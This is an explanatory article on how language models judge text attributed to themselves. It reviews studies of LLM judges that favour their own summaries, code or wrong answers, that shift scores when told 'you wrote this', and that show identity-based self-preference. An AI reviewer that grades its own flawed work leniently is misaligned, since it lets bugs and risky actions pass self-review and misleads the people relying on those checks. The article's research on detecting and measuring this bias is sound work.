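# How language models judge text attributed to themselves, and what this does to self-review

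## What it means for a model to review its own text

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Self-review means asking a model to check, score or correct text that it produced. This is convenient because the model is already available, but the model may judge the same text more favourably when the prompt or conversation presents it as the model's own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) call this tendency self-attribution bias in their paper *Self-Attribution Bias*. Text presented this way is self-attributed text, whether or not the model wrote it.

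Language models review their own text in many settings. Coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, review their own pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). Writing tools have a model criticise a draft and then revise it. LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare texts in place of a human marker, sometimes judge text they wrote themselves. In safety checks, an assistant with access to email or a computer rates the risk of an action it has proposed, and the rating can determine whether the action goes ahead.

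### How earlier words reach the model

A language model receives a chat as one continuous document. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text to continue whatever it is given. The result, called a base model, has no settled habit of answering questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook *The RLHF Book*, gives the example that a base model shown "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on requests paired with good replies, teaches the model to answer "Paris".

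For this to work, the document has to show who is speaking, which is the job of the chat template. This small piece of code turns a list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and produces. Each message has a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The template shows these roles by adding special markers around the messages, and the markers differ from model to model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, compares two models built on the same base. Zephyr has a marker for each speaker, while Mistral-7B-Instruct marks only the start and end of the user's messages, so the assistant's words are whatever falls outside those markers. Many templates finish with a marker that opens an assistant reply, which the model then continues. Without that last marker, the model may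 continue the user's message instead.

A model treats text in the assistant turn as its own words and text in the user turn as the user's. Instruction tuning reinforces this difference, because developers usually train the model to predict only the assistant replies. But people or other models often wrote those replies, so even in training, text in the assistant turn was not necessarily the model's own.

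Everything the model can draw on while it writes, including the reply in progress, has to fit in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a "working memory". In current Claude models, the window holds up to a million tokens. By default, the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface other programs use to reach Claude, tells developers to send the full conversation with every request, and OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Some services store the conversation and resend it for the developer, but the model still reads the same text.

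When a user asks a model whether the function it wrote a minute ago is right, the model has a transcript in which the function appears in an assistant turn, but no memory of writing it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed model the same way: "its context is its record of what it wrote".

How much of its earlier work a model can see during a review varies. Many models write out reasoning before they answer. With recent Claude models, this reasoning stays in the conversation on later turns by default, but Anthropic removes it for many older ones, so a model may review its earlier text with or without the reasoning behind it. A new conversation may also include information from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a feature that can draw on past chats, though it does not retain every detail, and Anthropic's coding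 agent loads notes from its earlier sessions when a new one starts. Anyone who opens a new chat to get a review without history needs to check that such features are off.

### Putting words in the assistant turn

A developer who resends the history with each request can also change it, and Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. Researchers use this to put text of their choice in place of the model's own words, and they call such text a prefill. Anthropic uses the word only for an assistant message placed last, which the model then continues, and its models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation reject requests of that kind. Khullar and colleagues also use it for a complete earlier turn, which those newer models still accept. The broader sense is more useful for questions of authorship, since it covers any text that an experimenter places in the assistant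 turn so that it looks like something the model said.

A model may not mistake a prefill, which is text someone else put in its turn, for its own writing. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell inserted or edited assistant messages from untouched ones. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses a more direct test, in which the model is told there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the opening of its reply and is asked to judge whether they did. If models can tell, then a prefill is a weaker signal of authorship than its position in the model's turn suggests.

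A second pair of terms describes where a text actually came from. On-policy text was generated by the judging model itself, while off-policy text comes from another model, a person or an experimenter. (Khullar and colleagues are a little stricter and count a text as on-policy only if the model generated it during the current interaction.) Origin and attribution can vary independently. A function written by a human programmer and inserted in the assistant turn is off-policy but self-attributed. If a user pastes a function that the model wrote yesterday into a new chat without comment, the function is the model's own work but is not attributed to anyone.

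### One function, four presentations

Suppose the task is to return the last *n* entries of a list, and the answer in the programming language Python is this:

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

The minus sign makes Python count from the end of the list, and the function works for *n* = 1, 2 or 3. For *n* = 0 it should return an empty list, but minus zero is zero, so Python starts at the beginning and returns the whole list. The bug is a fair test for a reviewer because it is easy to miss but easy to confirm.

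The simplest way to ask for a review is to paste the function into a user turn in a new conversation, call it "a proposed function" and request a mark from 0 to 10 for correctness. The message doesn't identify an author. If the model wrote the function, the only evidence of that is its style, meaning the names, the layout and the preference for a one-line solution. This is the usual baseline, though it is not perfectly neutral. Text in a user turn may look like the user's own work, and a model that tends to agree with users (sycophancy) might give it a higher mark. Khullar and colleagues therefore also tried baseline wordings such as "another model wrote this" and "objectively judge this".

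In stated attribution, the user adds "you wrote this" to the same message. The claim may be false, and it conflicts with the text's position in the user's part of the conversation, which suggests that the user wrote it.

In the third presentation, the experimenter removes the label and moves the function into an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to grade it. This is attribution by position, because only the function's place in the conversation implies that the model wrote it. The surrounding conversation varies between experiments. In the format that Khullar and colleagues print for rating code, the inserted code comes first and the request for a rating follows. Li and colleagues test their texts both as the opening message and as a reply to a user's request, and the second order is closer to a real chat.

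The last presentation arises without staging when a user asks for the function, the model writes it, and the user asks the model to rate it. This is same-session review, whereas fresh-context review takes place in a new conversation without that history. Same-session review combines all the signals: the assistant turn, the request that the function answered, any reasoning the service has kept, and the model's own style. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, call this genuine authorship and contrast it with a "told label". In a variant, the user asks for the function and the rating together, and the model gives both in a single reply.

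| Presentation | Stated label | Place in the assistant turn | Real history of the writing | Familiar style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled, in a user turn | no | no | no | only if the text is on-policy |
| "You wrote this", in a user turn | yes | no | no | only if the text is on-policy |
| Inserted in an earlier assistant turn | no | yes | no | only if the text is on-policy |
| The conversation where the model wrote it | no | yes | yes | yes |

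The last two rows can describe the same input. If an experimenter copies the model's real reply into an assistant turn, with the original request and reasoning, the model receives the same sequence of tokens as in the live conversation, so it can't distinguish the copy from the original. When results for the two presentations differ, the text, the request or the reasoning must have differed.

### The attribution shift

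The simplest measure of leniency is a subtraction. Take one text, have the model rate it once as its own and once neutrally, and compute

attribution shift = *r*<sub>self</sub> − *r*<sub>baseline</sub>

where *r*<sub>self</sub> is the rating of the text presented as the model's own and *r*<sub>baseline</sub> the rating of the same text presented neutrally. With invented ratings: a model gives `last_items` 4 out of 10 for correctness when it stands unlabelled in a user turn, and 7 when it stands in an earlier assistant turn. The shift is 7 − 4 = +3. If a coding agent merges anything that scores 6 or more, those three points put the bug into the product.

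Leniency produces a positive shift in correctness ratings and a negative shift in risk ratings. A single pair of ratings is weak evidence, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and may rate the same text 4 on one run and 6 on the next. Experimenters therefore repeat the question and average over many texts.

The average shift in ratings can still mislead because it doesn't show which functions gained the points. If a model adds three points to good and bad functions alike, it ranks them as well as before, and a higher pass mark corrects for the increase. If it adds the points mainly to bad functions, the ratings of the two groups overlap and no pass mark separates them cleanly. Khullar and colleagues therefore measure the shift and also compare the average rating of code that fails its tests with that of code that passes.

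### Three reasons for a high mark

Suppose all we know is that a model gave its own function 9 out of 10. The model could be lenient toward its own code, it could be right, or it could have missed a bug that it would have missed in anyone's code.

An experiment can isolate leniency caused by attribution by keeping the text and the judging model fixed and changing only the signal of authorship. Style then can't explain a difference in ratings, because it is the same in both conditions. The fewer other things change, the stronger the evidence. Adding a label changes only a few words, while showing the text in the conversation where the model wrote it, instead of in a new one, also adds the earlier request and perhaps pages of reasoning. Any of this content, or the extra length, could affect the rating.

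A model shows self-preference only when it favours its own text by more than the difference in quality warrants, so identifying self-preference requires an independent measure of quality. Suppose a model scores its own version of a function 9 and a rival's 5, and only its own version handles *n* = 0 correctly. Running both functions shows that the preference is justified. For less clear-cut texts, experimenters use human ratings or a program with fixed rules, since a second language model could reintroduce the bias they are looking for.

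Inability is the easiest of the three to overlook because it leaves the attribution shift at zero. A model that gives the buggy function 9 in all four presentations shows no bias, but it is useless as a reviewer. An evaluator can test for this by planting a known error in an unlabelled text in a new conversation. A model that misses the error there lacks the skill, at least for that error. If it finds the error there but passes over it in self-attributed text, it has the skill, but the presentation kept it from using it. A test set full of errors that the model can't find will also hide leniency, because ratings already near the top of the scale can't rise much further.

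Using a different model as the neutral judge makes it harder to isolate the effect of authorship. Guey and Bougault compare how often the model that wrote a draft rejects a correct fix with how often a fresh model rejects it, using a rule-based program to decide which fixes are correct. But their fresh model comes from a different family, and some models are stricter than others. As they point out, the gap for any one model therefore reflects both authorship and the strictness of the model it is compared with. They suggest having every other family judge each draft. Using the author model itself in a new conversation avoids the difference in strictness, but its own style may still be familiar to it.

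Researchers often ask whether a model is "reluctant" to fault its own text or to accept a correction. Here, "reluctant" means that the model rejects text less often, marks it higher, or changes it less when the text is attributed to itself than when the same text is attributed to another source. The term describes behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. Li and colleagues also set subjective experience aside, because there is no accepted test for it, and study only whether a model handles its own messages differently from other people's.

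## Favouring one's own text without being told whose it is

A model comparing two unlabelled texts in a new conversation has no assistant turn to show which one it wrote. Even so, researchers had noticed by 2023 that models used as judges tended to score their own replies above those of other models. The higher scores could be deserved, but if they aren't, something in the texts must be causing them. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether models favour their own text because they recognise it.

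### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues sampled 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human summary of each article. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 2 then wrote their own summaries. The researchers showed each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. They asked which summary it preferred and, in a separate prompt, which it had written.

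The score for each question is the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means no preference. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

GPT-4 scored 0.67 for self-recognition on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, and its self-preference scores were 0.71 and 0.91. Llama 2 scored within 0.02 of 0.5 on both measures. GPT-3.5 slightly favoured its own summaries on XSUM (0.58) and slightly favoured others' on CNN/DailyMail (0.43). Human annotators saw smaller differences in quality than GPT-4 did, preferring its summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time.

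To find out whether recognition drives preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a small set of examples to pick out their own summary from a pair. After training on 500 XSUM articles, GPT-3.5's self-recognition on other XSUM articles rose from 0.54 to 0.90. Its self-preference rose from 0.58 to 0.90, although the training examples never asked which summary was better. Both scores also rose on CNN/DailyMail, to about 0.75. Llama 2's results were weaker, with recognition scores between 0.45 and 0.79 after the same amount of training. Across all the runs, the relationship between the two scores was roughly linear.

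Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence that recognition causes preference, and they tested two other explanations. The first was that fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, which might justify their preference, but the judges slightly preferred the old summaries to the new ones. The second was that the extra training itself had some general effect, so they fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line relating recognition to preference.

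But these control results also suggest that a fine-tuned model may keep answering the question it was trained on, even when asked a different one. When GPT-3.5 learned to compare the lengths of CNN/DailyMail summaries, its recognition score on that collection fell from 0.48 to 0.17 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.19. Length training probably taught the model nothing about authorship. More likely, it learned to pick the longer summary and kept doing so whatever the question was. The prompts are very similar, and all of them require the answer "1" or "2". A model trained on recognition could likewise have answered "which do you prefer?" as if the question were "which did you write?", which would explain why its two scores ended up almost identical.

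Even before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer a summary more strongly when it was more confident that the summary was its own (a rank correlation of about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement). However, a third factor, such as a familiar style, could raise both confidence and preference. The researchers note that one could test this by paraphrasing the summaries so that the model no longer recognises them, then measuring its preference again.

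### Familiar text and perplexity

A model could favour its own text without recognising it at all. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text they find easy to predict, and that their own text simply happens to be of this kind. The standard measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

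where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave each a probability of 1/2. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. If two of the probabilities were 1/8 instead, the product would be 1/256 and the perplexity 4. A model usually writes tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it.

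Now suppose a model compares its buggy one-line `last_items` with this version by a human programmer:

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    start = max(len(items) - n, 0)
    return items[start:]
```

If a model writes a one-line function that mishandles *n* = 0, and a human writes a version that correctly returns an empty list, the model might still prefer its own when asked to judge the two. The one-liner might have a perplexity of 2 for the model and the human version 4, which makes the one-liner more predictable to it. A judge that always picks the more predictable text would then pick its own buggy function, which looks like favouring its own work. But it would have picked the same one-liner just as readily if a different model had written it. To separate familiarity from authorship, an experimenter has to test whether a judge still favours its own texts over other texts of similar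 perplexity.

Wataoka and colleagues ran this test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared replies from two models. They first measured self-preference by checking how often a judge agreed with the human verdict. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges, and three of the weaker models undervalued their own replies. Part of GPT-4's gap may come from the quality of its replies, since people preferred them in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs and the exceptions may have been close calls.

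They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Four of the six judges in this test favoured the reply with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. With those four judges, replies with a similar perplexity advantage won about equally often whether or not the judge had written them, so familiarity seems to account for most of their preference for their own text.

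The test leaves out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because the researchers could not obtain their perplexity values, so the strongest bias remains unexplained. Wataoka and colleagues added newer Llama models and found that they also favoured low-perplexity text, but Chatbot Arena had no human verdicts on those models' own replies. In the cases they inspected, GPT-4 and the human judges mostly disagreed about style. When one user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-3.5 gave a plain list, while GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings. GPT-4 preferred its own reply.

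### When the preferred text is better

A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are correct. Summaries and open-ended chats are poor tests of this because people disagree about which text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers: competition mathematics problems from MATH500, multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and short programming tasks from MBPP+. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from a very small Llama to GPT-4o. The judges were not told which model had written each answer. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

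Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often and were also more accurate judges. To see how much of this preference was justified, Chen and colleagues looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the strongest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer in such a pair, they were right between 81% and 97% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers count these correct choices as legitimate self-preference.

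For the same pairs, Chen and colleagues also report how often five of the judges chose their own wrong answer over a rival's correct one. The table gives the percentages.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 | 73.4 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63.6 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 63.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

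Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer errors but more strongly favour their own wrong answers when they do err. Qwen fits this description, but Llama does not on the programming tasks, where the larger model did better than the smaller one. Some of the figures seem to depend on very few cases. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 100% of the time against five of the seven rivals, but only about half the time against the other two, one of which was GPT-4o. Each rival counts equally in the average, even when the judge made only a few errors that the rival avoided.

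The bigger difficulty is that a judge that can't identify the right answer may choose the wrong one, whoever wrote it. Judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they could reason before giving a verdict, which fits this explanation. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers in 57% of cases when it had to answer at once and 19% when it reasoned step by step first. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, where reasoning helps less if the model lacks the relevant fact, the rate fell only from 48% to 41%.

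To separate the two explanations, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds a control group of judgements in which none of the answers is the judge's own. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answer in 80% of cases and another model's wrong answer to similar questions in 75%. Only the 5-point difference could be self-preference, because the other 75 points reflect how badly the judge does on those questions. A high rate of favouring one's own wrong answers is therefore not enough to establish self-preference. With this baseline, 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

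Ratings also need correcting for the judge's general leniency. Suppose human experts give a model's text 6 out of 10 and the model gives it 8. If the model also rates all other text 1 point above the experts, only 1 of the 2 extra points is specific to its own text. An analyst can estimate this self-specific part from many ratings by treating each rating as the sum of the text's quality, the judge's general leniency, and an extra term for the judge's own text. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) proposes a statistical method to measure self-bias in LLM judges.

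Corrections of this kind depend on how quality is measured. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the judgements of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which makes the method easy to use on open-ended text. But if those models favour the same style as the judge, the bias will seem smaller than it is. With this measure, the researchers found that both the style of the replies and the data used in a judge's later training affected self-preference.

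### Can models tell which text is theirs?

If models favour their own text because they recognise it, they should be able to tell it apart from other models' text. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, among them stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. All ten models then read the texts one at a time. In one task they answered the yes-or-no question of whether they had written the text, and in the other they picked its author from a list of the ten models.

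Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. No model did better. Average accuracy was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. GPT-5 and several others almost never identified a text as their own, while Z.ai's GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of the texts, though other models had written most of those.

The models did no better at naming authors, and were right in 10% to 11% of cases, about what random guessing would give. On the long texts, 97.7% of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts, and only four of the ten models ever named themselves. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good prose with these well-known families. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely", but Gemini had written the text, and it used that phrase more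 than any other model.

Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, and that familiar style is a more plausible one. Their results make it hard to believe that a model knowingly promotes its own work, but a yes-or-no question about a single text also measures how willing a model is to claim authorship. GPT-5 once answered "no" and gave the reason that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GPT-4 behaved similarly in the study by Panickssery and colleagues. It picked out its own summary from a pair fairly often, but when shown that summary alone, it assigned only a 4% probability to having written it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may also have trained their models not to claim text as their own.

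*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024), an earlier study, looked inside a small chat model for the source of such claims. It first tested how well the model could recognise its own writing. The model could distinguish its own texts from human ones in all four collections. It also seemed able to distinguish them from other models' texts, but much of this ability depended on length, and it largely disappeared when the researchers trimmed all texts to the same size. Shown one text at a time, the model beat chance in three of the four collections, with accuracies from 57% to 66%. The base model, before chat training, did not beat chance.

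When Ackerman and Panickssery asked a model which text was its own, its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity (0.16 or less). The model's own texts had much lower perplexity than the human ones, and in most cases it would have done better by relying on perplexity. This doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who asked models which text was better, because a model can use different information to answer that question.

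Ackerman and Panickssery then searched for the information behind the authorship answers. As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had answered correctly, and subtracted the average activations for human texts from those for the model's own texts. This gave them a vector, the direction in which the activations differ when the model judges a text to be its own. Adding the vector to the activations in the middle layers made the model say it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model say it had written none of them.

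Adding the vector only while the model read the text, not while it answered, also had a strong effect. On an unrelated yes-or-no task, adding the vector at the most effective layer made no difference, so the vector does not simply make the model say yes. This is good evidence that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an internal signal for authorship that researchers can switch on and off. These results don't show whether the same signal affects how highly the model rates a text.

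### Confidence while reading self-written text

The researchers behind *From Simulation to Enaction* looked for recognition without asking the model about it. They measured entropy, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and *p* is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06 nats. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, while perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens already in the text.

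Five chat models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all the answers, and the researchers measured its entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) at every token. All five had lower entropy on their own answers than on the other models' answers. Predictability alone doesn't explain this, because if Llama's answers were simply more predictable, every model would have had its lowest entropy on them. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama didn't show it, which suggests that later training produces it.

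The researchers then instructed the models to play different characters, or personas. When all five models played a pirate, or all played a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the effect does not depend on the usual assistant style. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers under eight personas and read them under each of the eight. Its entropy was lowest when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. The signal therefore depends on how closely a text matches what the model would write in its current role, and not only on which model wrote it.

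Part of the explanation is close to the perplexity account. The researchers added one token at a time to a fixed context and found an approximately linear relationship:

Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a* (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

*H* is the entropy before the new token, Δ*H* is the change after it, and *S* is the token's surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. The positive number *a* measures how strongly unexpected tokens make the model less certain. For ordinary web text, *β* was close to zero, so a token that was as surprising as expected left the entropy about the same. In chat format, *β* was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after such a token. A model that reads its own text in a chat therefore has two reasons to become more confident, the chat format and the small number of surprises in the text.

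The model could also report on authorship directly, but through a different mechanism. Chat models tend to settle on a topic before they reply. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to "think of a food" and prefilled the start of an answer about haggis, the model usually reported that the text had been prefilled. When they replaced the information it had stored from the user's request with information from a request to describe haggis, the prefill matched the stored request and the model no longer reported it. Changing only the part of this information that tracks surprise or entropy did not change the report. A model can therefore respond differently to its own text and still fail to name the author when asked, which may explain why the entropy results differ from those of Bai and colleagues. But the entropy experiments used older models and simple prompts, and nobody has measured entropy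 in this way on the commercial models that did so badly at naming authors.

### Familiar style and attribution

None of the preference experiments with unlabelled text measures an attribution shift, because the judge compares its own text with someone else's, and the two differ in style, length and correctness as well as author. GPT-4's self-preference score of 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail summaries is compatible with an attribution shift of zero, since GPT-4 might have favoured those summaries just as much if they had been attributed to a person. Conversely, a model that shows no preference for its own style may still judge any text in its assistant turn more leniently.

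If Wataoka and colleagues are right, a model may overrate its own text even in a new conversation, and a different model may overrate it too if the text is equally predictable to it.

*From Simulation to Enaction* measured Llama-3.1-70B's entropy on the same answers in the assistant turn, in the user turn and without any chat format. Entropy was lowest in the assistant turn, both for the model's own answers and for those of other models, and it was lower for the model's own answers by the widest margin there. Position alone can therefore make a model more certain about how a text continues. This does not show that position also makes the model rate the text more highly, because a model can easily predict the next line of a function that it would mark as wrong.

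## Telling the model who wrote the text

If a judge gives a story outline a 5 when the prompt calls it "your own" and a 4 when the prompt attributes it to another model, either label could have changed the score. To find out which, the experimenter also needs the judge's score for the same outline with no label.

### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected all three scores from ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they had the models select sentences rather than write them. Each model chose the 20 sentences it considered most useful for a single story from a pool of 200 ready-made ones about events, characters, settings and style. Each did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. The selections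 differed enough between models that a simple statistical classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (how much the elements depend on one another). Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own selections well below the rest. The average preference for one's own selections was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave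 almost everything the same score.

Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that judges favour familiar text, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But this is a weak test of the perplexity account, because every sentence came from the same pool and the order was random. A model's own selection was therefore probably not much easier to predict word by word than the other selections.

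For the experiment with labels, the researchers formed 40 pairs for each judge, each made up of one of its own selections and one from another model that it had scored almost the same without labels. The judge then scored every selection on its own, once with an opening sentence that called it "your own selection" and once with a sentence that attributed it to "another language model". The prompts named no models, and half the labels were false. The average scores were:

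| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own selections | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Other models' selections | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and false labels changed it as much as true ones did. The text's actual author made almost no difference.

Comparing these scores with the unlabelled ones shows which way each label moved them. The table gives the change in points for each judge.

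| Judge | "Your own" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

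Six judges raised their scores for text labelled "your own" and lowered them for text labelled "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably did only the first, GPT-5.5 reliably did only the second, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for any labelled text. Averaged over the ten judges, self-attributed text scored only about 0.15 points higher than neutral text on a seven-point scale (the attribution shift), while text attributed to another model scored 0.28 points lower. About two-thirds of the gap between the two labels therefore comes from the lower scores.

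The total gap is more certain than this split. In the prompts that Chae and colleagues print, only the labelled version includes the detail that the sentences were picked "as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". This detail may have moved both labelled scores relative to the baseline. The researchers also had no human ratings of the selections, so nobody knows which of a judge's three scores was most accurate.

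A repeat of the experiment used text closer to ordinary writing. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a uniform style, and the judges scored them from 1 to 10. Telling a judge that a proposal was its own rather than another model's raised the overall score by 0.20 points. Relative to the length of the scale, this is about a third of the earlier effect. The score for novelty rose by 0.24 and the score for excitement by 0.21, but the score for feasibility fell by 0.12, and the score for expected effectiveness did not change reliably. General leniency would have raised all four scores, so the fall in feasibility suggests that the label also changes what a judge expects of the text, though the experiment doesn't show how.

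### Labels that name the model

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found that most of the models they tested gave text lower scores when it was labelled as their own. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a large Mistral model each write 50 short statements on each of 24 disputed topics, such as vaccination mandates and renewable energy. Each model then rated its agreement with each of the 4,800 statements on a scale from 0 to 1. In the blind condition, the prompt gave only the topic and the statement. In the self-attribution condition, the prompt also named the rating model and its country as the source, such as "Mistral, a LLM from France", whether or not that model had written the statement.

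When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. When the text was labelled as their own, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral agreed less, and o3-mini agreed slightly more. False labels had much the same effect as true ones, as in the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

But the same three models also agreed slightly less when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person" or to an unnamed language model, and o3-mini agreed slightly more in both cases. For the unnamed language model, the changes ranged from −0.85 to +0.6 percentage points. Some of the self-attribution effect may therefore come from mentioning any source. Agreement also started high and had little room to rise, so an increase would have been harder to detect than a decrease.

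The country in the label caused some of the largest changes. Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with a statement by Grok 2 in favour of Taiwan's independence was 50% when the prompt named no source. It dropped to 0% when the prompt named Deepseek Reasoner, "a LLM from China", as the author, and the model's output gave as the reason that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. All four models also agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China", and Deepseek Reasoner's average fell by about 6 percentage points compared with the blind condition.

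The ratings also measure agreement with an opinion rather than leniency toward errors. The prompts never used "you", so a label naming the judge model counts as self-attribution only if the model identifies itself by that name.

### Giving a model another identity

Some models do not correctly identify themselves by name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered this by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 a word-association task in which the model had to put one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each of 16 words. Half the words were positive, like "love" and "success", and half were negative, like "hate" and "failure". On the models' public websites, 87% to 98% of choices paired the model's own name with a positive word or the rival's name with a negative one.

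When the researchers repeated the task with GPT-4o through its API, the preference disappeared (51% and 53%, where 50% is chance). They suspected that the difference came from the website's hidden instructions, which apparently begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. Without such instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "Claude 2.0" when the researchers asked which version of Claude they were.

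The researchers assigned each model an identity with one line in the system prompt. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured the name GPT over Gemini in 94% of its choices. When they told it that it was Gemini, that figure fell to 0.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched its preference when told it was Claude, but showed no clear preference for either name when told it was ChatGPT. The preference mostly followed the assigned identity, not the true one. This held even for "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up, so the effect doesn't require a good reputation in the training data.

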